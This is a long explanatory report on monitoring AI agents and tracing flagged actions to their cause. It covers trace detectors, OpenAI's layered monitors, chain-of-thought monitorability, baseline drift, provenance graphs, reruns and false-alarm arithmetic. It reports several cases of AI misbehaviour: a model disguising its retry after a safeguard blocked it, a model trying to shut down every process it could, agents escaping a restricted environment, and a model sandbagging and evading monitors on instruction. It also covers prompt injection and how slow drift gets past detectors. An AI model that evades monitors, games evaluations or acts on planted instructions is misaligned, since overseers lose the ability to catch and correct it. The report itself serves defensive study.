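The training mainly taught the model to locate faults. It also carried over to an unfamiliar kind of task. A version trained without any traces from simulated physical environments detected faults in those environments almost as well as a version trained with them (F1 scores of 83.1% and 83.8%), but it located only 38% of the faults, compared with 53% for the other version.

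Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models can't locate such errors at any scale. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, because every untrained model they tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

The faults are also very different from misalignment. An agent that skilfully leaks a paper may never loop, misuse a tool or run too long, so TrajAD's high recall is little evidence of how well it would recognise the newspaper email.

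TrajAD checks the agent's trace at fixed intervals while the agent works. If it finds a fault, it stops the agent, which returns to the state before the fault and tries again. This is useful for a programming task, but it can't undo a sent email. Before sending an email or taking any other action that can't be undone, the agent has to wait for the check.

### Judging actions against the user's request

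A model can also judge traces without special training. With AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta's LlamaFirewall, a language model reads the original request and a list of the agent's actions, then judges whether the latest action serves some aim other than the user's. The prompt leaves out tool outputs, so the judge never reads instructions planted in them.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested AlignmentCheck on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to take over an agent. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of the hijacked runs and 17% of the harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 88% and 4%. Attacks are much rarer in real use than in the benchmark, so most flags there could still be false alarms. Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck's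 prompt on AgentDojo, so it might do less well elsewhere.

For the document agent, this method would probably catch the planted instruction, since the employee asked for an email to a lawyer and the agent wrote to a newspaper. If a hostile employee asked the agent to email the newspaper, there would be no mismatch for the judge to flag, but the recipient rule would still catch the email.

Judge models need clear instructions, but Arora told The Indian Express that companies rarely tell them specifically what to look for. Judge models also depend on the log, and models often fail to detect when someone has removed or changed an entry.

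### From single actions to whole runs

A monitor can review each action before it happens. The Indian Express describes a basic version from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which one model reviews an agent's proposed action and sends it to a person if it looks harmful. According to METR, this can fail if the action falls outside the monitor's criteria, never reaches the monitor, or evades detection, or if the person who reviews a flag clears it by mistake.

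A sequence of actions can also be harmful when no single action looks wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened during internal use of a model designed to work for long periods. In one case, the model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem when a safeguard blocked it. The model then disguised its next attempt so that the safeguard wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

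OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but gives no counts. In one of the missed actions, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop, and failed only because the attempt timed out.

By August, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involved tools and its more capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small classifiers that check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If staff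 can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers: activation probes (small classifiers), a model that reviews the run, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People then respond to the alerts. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes, to find problems that the probes missed. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. If the reviewer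 raises a concern, the investigative agent can reconstruct the sequence of events from the available transcripts.

OpenAI tested the system on recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, although OpenAI built the system after studying the attack. A 30-minute delay is short for an attack that takes days, but much too long for the document agent, which can send an email within seconds of receiving a request.

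### How useful written reasoning remains

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, warns that this ability to monitor reasoning might be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

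In March 2026, chains of thought looked like a fairly secure signal of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little control over what their reasoning contained, which makes it hard for them to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of it.

Monitoring a model's reasoning had become less reliable by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking reasoning.

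OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the model's system card as reporting that monitorability also decreased in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card calling the decrease "substantial".

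OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This may well reflect a real improvement, but a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning would also raise fewer flags if that reasoning revealed less. The comparison is therefore most convincing where the actions alone would have justified a flag.

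Some outside researchers worry more about the models that will follow. Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that reuses the same layers and can do more computation without producing more text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy the design and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

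In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they too expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

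Written reasoning is still worth monitoring, because if a model openly plans to leak a paper, the firm has time to stop it. But a firm that monitors only the reasoning could lose much of its protection when it upgrades the model. The recipient rule and TraceAegis would be less vulnerable to an upgrade, because both use only the agent's tool calls.

### When normal behaviour changes

Drift is a change in normal behaviour that makes a baseline out of date. It can begin when the firm gives the document agent a new model, a new tool or a different kind of task. None of these changes is misbehaviour, but a detector may flag them all.

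To measure the effect of new tools, Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic traces, and then hid tool names during testing so that the detectors treated those tools as unfamiliar. A detector that used the sequence of tools flagged 4.5% of harmless traces when every tool was familiar and 74% when none was. When about half of the calls used unfamiliar tools, the detectors that relied on tool names no longer outperformed a simpler one that ignored the names.

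The sequence detector produced these false alarms because its training traces contained no unknown tools. It had a placeholder for such tools but never learned what the placeholder should mean, so unfamiliar tools raised the scores of harmless traces at test time. Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed this by randomly replacing some tool names with the placeholder during training. The false-alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, regardless of how many tools were new.

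New tasks that used familiar tools made no measurable difference to detection. New domains were harder, even for a detector that could interpret the names of new tools. In three of the five domains, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. In the other two, the share of attacks it caught fell to 35% and 62%.

When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, none ranked hijacked runs above harmless ones better than chance. One detector had been almost perfect when trained and tested within AgentDojo, but it had mostly learned to recognise that benchmark's attack phrases. AlignmentCheck, which they had not trained on either benchmark, still worked. A firm that keeps changing its agent's tools may therefore do better with a general judge like AlignmentCheck than with a detector trained on older traces.

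These tests didn't isolate the effect of a new model, but one could cause drift. GPT-5.5 sometimes sends several tool calls in one reply. If the document agent's previous model always sent one at a time, the new model could produce unfamiliar sequences of calls while doing the same work.

Retraining the detector on recent runs, the obvious remedy, may make it accept misbehaviour that nobody noticed. Suppose the firm rebuilds its collection of three-call sequences every month from the runs that the detector didn't flag or that a reviewer cleared. In March, a busy reviewer clears a run in which a planted instruction made the agent skip the address book. The sequence read–read–email then enters the baseline, and the detector stops flagging it in April.

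Some designs make this kind of error hard to undo. In TraceAegis, new runs can add relationships between tools but can't invalidate the ones it has already learned. A relationship added by a single bad run could therefore stay in the baseline unless the firm removed the run and rebuilt the baseline. The conditions may be more robust, because TraceAegis tells the language model to keep those that appear in most instances and remove outliers. But this protects the firm only while bad runs are rare.

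Slow changes can also get past a detector whose baseline keeps updating. Suppose the firm flags any run in which the agent opens over 20% more files than in the previous month's largest run. If the largest run in January opened 10 files, the agent could open 12 in February, 14 in March and 26 by July without being flagged. Arora describes a similar problem, in which an agent gains access to more tools and systems until it does far more than anyone originally approved, without any single moment looking like an incident.

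The firm can limit this by keeping a fixed set of runs that people have reviewed carefully, and comparing each new baseline with both that set and last month's baseline. Before the new baseline takes effect, a reviewer should look at the sequences it would accept for the first time. In the example above, the only such sequence would be read–read–email, and the reviewer could ask why the agent had stopped using the address book.

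Retraining on bad behaviour doesn't change written rules, so the approved list of recipients would still stop the newspaper email. But rules also go out of date. If the outside lawyer leaves the case and nobody updates the list, the agent can keep sending confidential papers to her, and neither the rule nor the learned pattern will flag it.

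## How a flagged action is traced to its cause

After a detector flags the email to the newspaper, an investigator traces the email back to whatever put the newspaper's address in it. The usual tool is a provenance graph, a diagram in which each link leads from a result to something that helped produce it.

### Actions, data and actors

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published a general format for such graphs, *PROV-DM* (2013), which defines three types of node. An activity is something that happens over time, such as an email call. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a file or an address. The third type is any person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. W3C calls these "agents", but "actors" is clearer when the subject is AI.

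A provenance record links actions to the data they *used* or *produced*. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of Betty, a blogger who spots an apparent error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. Using the record, she can trace the chart back to the step that drew it, the regional totals used in that step, the step that produced those totals, and the government dataset and list of regions they came from. She can look for the error at each point. The record also names Derek, who carried out both steps, and the company he worked for.

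The core of the format has no link for "authorised". The nearest link is delegation, in which one actor works on behalf of another, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome. Delegation can show that the document agent acted for an employee, but not that anyone approved a particular email. A firm can add its own link, since the format allows extensions, or record the approval as data. With the second option, the log shows that the user alvarez's approval produced grant g-5531 and that the email to the lawyer used that grant. An unapproved email can then be identified because it has no link to a grant.

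### From the email back to the address

Suppose the agent listed the folder, read three files and emailed a confidential paper to the newspaper. The investigator could trace the email in four steps:

1. Start from the mail gateway's record of the delivery and find the email call that produced it.
2. Separate the data that the call used, which were an address and an attachment. *Agent-Sentry* builds its graph this way, with a separate link for each argument of a call.
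3. Follow the attachment to the file read that produced it, and from there to the folder that the employee named in the request. Nothing on this branch is unusual.
4. Search everything the model received before the call for the newspaper's address, and follow the address to its source.

A program can do much of this by reading the log from the last entry to the first. It keeps an event only if the event affected something already in the graph early enough to influence the flagged action. If the agent read a file at 10:02 and somebody edited it at 10:05, the program leaves out the edit.

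The search is much easier when the log has named fields, such as those the Flight Recorder stores for each event. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by planting a hostile instruction in a synthetic log and asking five questions, including which guardrail had checked the harmful action and whether another agent had delegated it. In a plain log, a text search for guardrail checks returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant (a precision of 0.013), and a search for delegation returned 13, again with one relevant (0.077). Queries on the named fields found every relevant entry and nothing else for all five questions. In a second scenario, where an agent had acted on the wrong environment, the text search did better, returning one irrelevant entry alongside the right one.

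The test probably exaggerates the recorder's advantage. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failures, wrote the queries and ran the test only once. They compared their recorder with plain logging instead of a mature audit system, and they acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the query software. The text search looked for general words such as "guardrail", while the structured query named the exact rule. If the plain log contained the rule's name, searching for it might have removed much of the difference.

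### Four places the trace can end

| Where the address first appears | What this supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| In a file, with an instruction to send the paper there | An attack by whoever wrote the instruction | Who put the file in the folder |
| In the employee's request | Misuse, or a mistake by the employee | Who was signed in, and what they were allowed to send |
| In a lookup result, after the model asked for "outside counsel" | A software fault | Who last changed the address-book entry |
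| Nowhere in the log | A gap in the log, an error by the model, or misalignment | Other components' records, then reruns of the agent |

An address in a file is weak evidence of an attack unless the file also contains an instruction to use it. The address might just be a newspaper's contact details at the bottom of a press cutting. Even if there is a clear instruction, the outsider who wrote it may not be the only cause. Ezell and colleagues show how causes can combine in a similar case, where malicious text redirects an agent and the developer has failed to filter what the agent reads. The firm can fix the filter even if it never identifies the outsider.

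If the address is in the request, the employee may have pasted the wrong one, or someone else may have used their computer. The investigator therefore has to interview the employee and check the login records.

A wrong lookup result could be a fault or an attack. Liu and colleagues distinguish tool outputs that are wrong without harmful intent from outputs someone crafted to steer the agent. The two can look identical in the agent's log, so the investigator has to check the address book's history. If a routine data import overwrote the lawyer's entry, the cause was a fault. If an unknown account changed only that entry an hour before the run, the change was probably deliberate.

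When the address appears nowhere in the log, the investigator has reason to examine the model, but there may be an innocent explanation. The log may have failed to record a lookup, the agent may have retrieved the address from a memory file it saved in an earlier run, or the model may have learned the newspaper's public address in training and confused it with the lawyer's.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) proposes checking whether each part of an action can be traced to information the model received. An argument that the model invented could not be. The paper counts invented arguments as misalignment, but inventing an argument can be a simple error, which doesn't show that the model was pursuing a goal. *Agent-Sentry* labels a source it can't identify as unknown and treats it as hostile. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to block an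 email, since a wrong guess only delays the email, but it is a poor way to decide who was to blame.

### Every earlier input is a candidate

The first three endings are also less certain than the table suggests. An instruction in a file shows what the model received, but not why it sent the email. The harness normally gives the model the full history of the run at each step, so the graph records the request, all three files and every tool result as inputs to the email call. Any of them may have influenced it.

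A chain of use and production is necessary for one thing to derive from another, but not sufficient. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. W3C's provenance format doesn't specify how to establish whether one thing influenced another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, calls for tracing why an agent selected a tool as well as where the tool's arguments came from. The harness can record possible sources for the arguments, but it can't observe the reason for the choice.

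The number of possible causes grows quickly as a run gets longer. If each step in a 100-step run uses the results of all earlier steps, the graph has 4,950 links (100 × 99 / 2).

### The browser with 225 connections

Researchers who trace break-ins on ordinary computers call this problem dependence (or dependency) explosion. Lee, Zhang and Xu staged an example in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. Over 29 minutes, a user running an email program and Firefox received 14 emails and visited 11 websites. One email linked to a malicious page, from which the user downloaded and ran a program that opened a back door into the computer.

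An administrator who finds the back door can easily trace its file to Firefox, but Firefox had made 225 network connections, and any of them could have delivered the file. If the administrator traces it back to the email program, any of 14 emails could be the source. This ambiguity comes from the assumption, described by Ma, Zhai and colleagues, that everything a program writes depends on everything it read earlier.

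Choosing the connection closest in time to the download would have led the administrator to Google, because Firefox loads several pages at once and saves files after a delay. Lee and colleagues compared the standard log with three other remedies:

| Method | Links in the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard log of system calls | 354 | Every connection and email remains a candidate |
| Also record which part of a file each program used | 354 | No improvement, because the programs read whole files |
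| Split each program's activity at every network read | 145 | Loses the path to the malicious email |
| BEEP, their own method | 23 | Leads to the malicious email and website |

BEEP divides a program's activity into units. Most long-running programs run a loop that waits for an event, handles it and waits again, so each pass through the loop usually handles one email or one page. BEEP logs where each unit starts and ends, and when one unit passes work to another. All 94 long-running programs that Lee and colleagues examined had such loops, and the logging slowed programs by less than 1.4%. Other researchers have recorded programs in enough detail to replay them with finer tracking, or have reduced the suspicion attached to data as it moves further from its source.

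BEEP's approach doesn't carry over well to a language model, which has no loop that handles one file at a time. It takes in the whole history at once, and any part of that history can affect any word of the reply. A firm can get some of the benefit by starting a new run for every task, so that an email about one client can't depend on another client's files. But this doesn't help the investigator work out which of three files in the same run led to the flagged action.

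For agents, one remedy is to draw fewer links. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) links an earlier output to a later argument only if they share an exact value, such as a web address or file name, and the match is unique. A similar rule for email addresses would work well if only one file contained the newspaper's address. It would produce no link if two files contained the address, or if the planted instruction said "send this to the paper that covered the last trial" and the model supplied the address itself.

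*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that looks for content that an agent copied into an action and content that affected its decision without appearing in the action. It also tracks content that the agent stores in memory and retrieves later. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. Its developers also built the benchmark, so NeuroTaint may do less well on other agents. It can only infer from the record that content influenced a decision, and the investigator needs to rerun the agent to test that inference.

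### Rerunning the agent with one input removed

If the planted instruction caused the email, the agent should send it much less often when the instruction is missing. An investigator can test this by restoring the run to the point before the agent read the file, removing the instruction and letting the agent continue. The investigator also has to replace the email tool with a harmless substitute, so that the reruns don't leak the paper again.

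The agent needs to run many times because a model can respond differently to the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that the responses of models on shared servers vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness, because the servers' arithmetic depends on how many requests they process together. Shah therefore compares how often the bad outcome occurs under each condition.

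The numbers in this example are invented:

| Version of the run | Reruns | Emails to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 100 | 80 |
| Planted instruction removed | 100 | 4 |
| Harmless passage of the same length removed | 100 | 78 |

Removing the instruction reduces the rate by 76 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65 to 83. The harmless passage makes almost no difference, so the instruction's content matters and not just the length of the file. A single rerun would have been much less informative, because the agent behaved properly in 20 of 100 runs even with the instruction in place, and one good run after removing it could easily have been luck. Something other than the instruction must have led to the four remaining emails, so they need an explanation too.

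Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that blaming an agent's behaviour on something in its history should require evidence from reruns, or from a method that reruns have validated. Someone who only reads the log can't tell a cause from something that was merely present. Models aren't reliable at this either. Shah reports that the best accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark for finding the step that caused a failure, was about 14%.

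#### Finding the decisive step

An agent often decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Blaming the refund call would be a mistake because the agent had already decided to make it.

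To find the decision behind the flagged action, Shah's method keeps everything before a given step, has the model choose that step again and lets the run continue. It repeats this for each step. When the model chooses again at an early step, it also makes every later choice again, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the last step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference, since the outcome is settled after that.

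Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Suppose the leak happens only if the agent both opens the planted file and skips the address book. Changing either step prevents the leak, so each looks fully responsible and the blame adds up to about 200%. Shah also calculates Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. In a synthetic test with two jointly responsible steps and one irrelevant one, the values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. They summed to 0.909, and the true total was 0.91.

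These results show that the calculations work when the answer is known. Shah tested them only on synthetic cases with imitation tools, so the results don't show how accurate the method would be in a real investigation.

*AgentSentry* (2026), which is unrelated to *Agent-Sentry*, separates the user's influence from that of retrieved content. It reruns a step under four conditions, with the user's request intact or masked and the retrieved content unchanged or cleaned of instructions. If the document agent still tries to email the newspaper when the request is masked, but stops when the file is cleaned, the file is the more likely cause. If masking the request stops the email and cleaning the file makes no difference, the employee's request is the more likely cause.

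#### Whether the rerun matches the original

A rerun is useful only if it recreates the original conditions closely enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with saved states from an agent benchmark whose tools failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a model to rule out the model as a source of differences. When the tools failed 5% of the time, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases, and at 20% it differed in 20 of 24. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

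The saved states omitted the position of the random-number generator, which determined when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored it, every run matched. The final scores had been the same throughout, so an investigator who checked only the scores would have missed the differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test whether such differences change a model's behaviour.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise separates the question of which reconstructed runs are fit for analysis from the question of whether an explanation is correct. For the document agent, the first row of the invented table is a basic check on the reconstruction. If the agent never emailed the newspaper in 100 unchanged reruns, the investigator should suspect that the reconstruction lacks something important, such as a memory file or the original version of the model.

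### When the trace leads to the model

Reruns are especially useful when the log contains no source for the address. If the agent still writes to the newspaper in a fair share of reruns when given only the recorded inputs, it is less likely that the log is missing a lookup. Shah's method then allows the investigator to replace the model. If several other models never write to the newspaper under the same conditions, the original model probably has an unusual tendency to do so.

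That tendency could still be an ordinary error, such as confusing a law firm with a newspaper of a similar name. Changing the document's contents would help to distinguish error from misalignment. An agent that sends the newspaper routine invoices as readily as evidence of fraud is probably confused about the address. If it sends only the evidence of fraud, and does so across several file names and requests, misalignment is a much better explanation. The same tests are worth running when the address does appear in the folder, since a misaligned model could have taken it from there.

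Establishing the tendency doesn't explain how the model acquired it. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even with access to its own training process, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each seemingly beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem.

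## False alarms and missed cases

Tracing one email to its cause can take hundreds of reruns, a search through the address book's history and an interview with an employee. A firm can do this for a few flagged runs a week but not for thousands, so it matters how many flags are false alarms.

That depends on recall (the share of harmful runs that the detector flags), the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless runs that it flags) and frequency (the share of all runs that are harmful). Together they determine precision, the share of flagged runs that are harmful:

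precision = (recall × frequency) / (recall × frequency + false-alarm rate × (1 − frequency))

### Ten harmful runs in a million

Suppose document agents complete a million runs, of which 10 are harmful, and the detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. On average, the runs would divide like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 989,990 | 989,991 |

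Precision is just under 0.1%, so reviewers would open about 1,050 flagged runs for each harmful one. The detector flags only one in a hundred harmless runs, but there are about 100,000 harmless runs for every harmful one. Catching all 10 harmful runs would still leave precision at about 0.1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to nearly 1%.

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the harm is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this to a small computer network that produces a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, for a total of 20 records in a million. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms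 to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% made much less difference, reducing the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% when the false-alarm rate was 1 in 100,000.

Axelsson also calculated that when no alarm sounds, there is almost certainly no intrusion. In the example above, only about one unflagged run in two million is harmful. This is less reassuring than it seems, because a detector that never flagged anything would still classify about 99.999% of runs correctly. If a single leaked paper could ruin a client's case, the firm should ask what share of harmful runs its detector catches.

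### TraceAegis at realistic frequencies

Benchmarks usually contain far more harm than real use does. On the clinic agent with DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis had a recall of 96.3% and a precision of 96.7%. Liu and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for this test, but their other figures imply one. TraceAegis caught 289 of 300 abnormal traces. If the test also contained 300 normal traces, 10 false alarms would match the published precision and the published accuracy of 96.5%, and the false-alarm rate would be 3.3%. With all 1,300 normal traces in the benchmark, the same precision would have meant an accuracy of nearly 99%, so an even split is much more likely.

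The table shows how precision would change if harmful runs became rarer while recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same. The first row comes from test results, and the other rows are calculated.

| Share of runs that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the test | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% |

If one run in a thousand is harmful, then in every 100,000 runs TraceAegis would flag about 96 of the 100 harmful ones, along with 3,330 harmless ones.

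Other detectors have similar or higher false-alarm rates. AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether an action serves the user's request, flagged 4% of harmless runs with its better model. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded traces but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports recall at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%. It avoids F1 scores because they change with the share of harmful traces, which is about half in the benchmark's main set of split-up harmful requests. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate doesn't depend on that share, which makes detectors easier to compare, but a 10% limit would still allow 100,000 false flags in a million harmless runs.

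### What a test without errors proves

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test might seem to avoid the problem. When Dai and colleagues fixed their rules in advance, their check for invented or altered log entries flagged none of 84 honest logs. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 84 independent logs is (1 − p)^84. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/84) ≈ 0.035

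A check with a false-alarm rate of 3.5% would therefore produce no false alarms in 84 runs about one time in 20. The test rules out higher rates with 95% confidence but can't rule out 3.5%, which would mean 35,000 false flags in a million honest logs. (A two-sided interval is slightly wider and ends at 4.3%.) The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the runs were not fully independent. They came from three harnesses, each running the same 14 tasks twice.

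For large samples, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. A firm would need about 300,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below Axelsson's 1 in 100,000.

Claims about recall have the same weakness. If only 10 runs in a million are harmful, ordinary use provides too few to measure recall, so a firm has to stage harmful runs. Even if the detector catches all 20 staged runs, its true recall could still be as low as 86%, and real misbehaviour may be harder to recognise than the staged kind.

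### Thresholds and the reviewers' time

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, the 10,000 flags in the first example would take 1,667 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to find nine or ten harmful runs. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive for security teams, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

Most detectors give each run a score, and the firm chooses the threshold above which a run is flagged. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) sets the threshold using only runs known to have succeeded, so that about 10% of successful runs would exceed it. A firm can do this without any examples of failure. It could also raise the threshold until the detector flags no more runs than its reviewers can handle.

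A higher threshold also misses more harmful runs. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful runs form two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the detector again has 95% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False flags per million runs | Harmful runs flagged, out of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 7.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 6.0 | 5.7% |
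| 0.001% | 10 | 3.8 | 28% |

With the strictest threshold, reviewers would open about 14 runs and find four of the ten harmful ones. Real results may be worse, because unusual but harmless runs can produce extreme scores more often than a bell curve would predict.

Catching four out of ten runs is far too few to stop confidential papers from leaving the firm. But if all ten runs result from the same misaligned tendency in one model, the firm may need to catch only one to start an investigation. If the detector caught each run independently with a probability of 38%, it would catch at least one of the ten more than 99% of the time. The catches may not be independent, though, because the detector might miss the same kind of behaviour every time.

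#### Flags per call and flags per run

A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector for agents that leak information, with a threshold that flags 5% of benign calls. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the reviewer checks about 5% of calls. If a flag stops the agent, the relevant rate is the share of runs with at least one flag, which was 59%. That share would have been about 69% if each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged. It was lower because flags tended to occur in the same runs.

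A firm that wants to stop agents automatically therefore needs a much stricter threshold, set per run. The paper's example threshold still flagged about one in twenty runs in which the agent refused to leak. That threshold was chosen using the same test runs, so new runs might produce more false alarms.

Requiring a second detector to agree can also reduce false alarms. In the first example, if another detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate made its errors independently, both would flag about nine harmful runs and 100 harmless ones, raising precision from 0.1% to about 8%. But detectors that read the same trace may be misled by the same unusual but harmless action. A weak second detector can also cause missed cases. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, a text-based check missed most leaks at the strict threshold, so requiring its agreement discarded leaks that the main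 detector had caught.

OpenAI's layered monitoring works similarly. According to NDTV Profit, the small classifiers in the first layer are designed to catch as many risks as possible, even if that means more false alarms, and later layers use more computing power on what remains. For OpenAI's most sensitive work, a final automated investigator compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation. This evidence is valuable because its errors are less likely to match those of a monitor that reads only the transcript.

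#### When reviewers stop believing alarms

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may begin to clear them without checking properly. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version of his paper, Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he used research on people who operate power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half of its alarms were false. At every threshold in the table above, at least half of the alarms are false. Axelsson also mentions advice about burglar alarms, dating from at least 1948, that an intruder should act during normal working hours because the staff are then used to false alarms.

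Reviewing alerts can stay manageable if there are few of them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day. OpenAI staff had deliberately triggered many of these as tests. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious cases such as coherent scheming.

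These figures show that the monitor raised few alarms, but not how many cases it missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. That is good evidence about misbehaviour that employees can notice, but a case that both the monitor and the employees missed would not appear in the comparison.

When there are too many flags to review, Naagarajan and Streif recommend ranking runs by score. Reviewers start with the highest score and work down until they run out of time, so a low-precision detector can still be useful. A firm should also consider how much damage each run could do. For the document agent, a moderately suspicious run that emailed an attachment to a new address should come before a very unusual run that only read files.

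Severity ratings can understate the importance of failed attempts, which cause no damage but may reveal a dangerous tendency. OpenAI, for example, gave a low severity rating to its model's failed attempt to shut down every process it could. A firm could rank such attempts by what would have happened if they had succeeded.

### Unusual and misaligned are different things

The calculations so far count every harmful run as a case worth finding, whatever its cause. A firm looking specifically for misalignment has a harder task, because a misaligned model may behave normally and unusual behaviour can have other causes.

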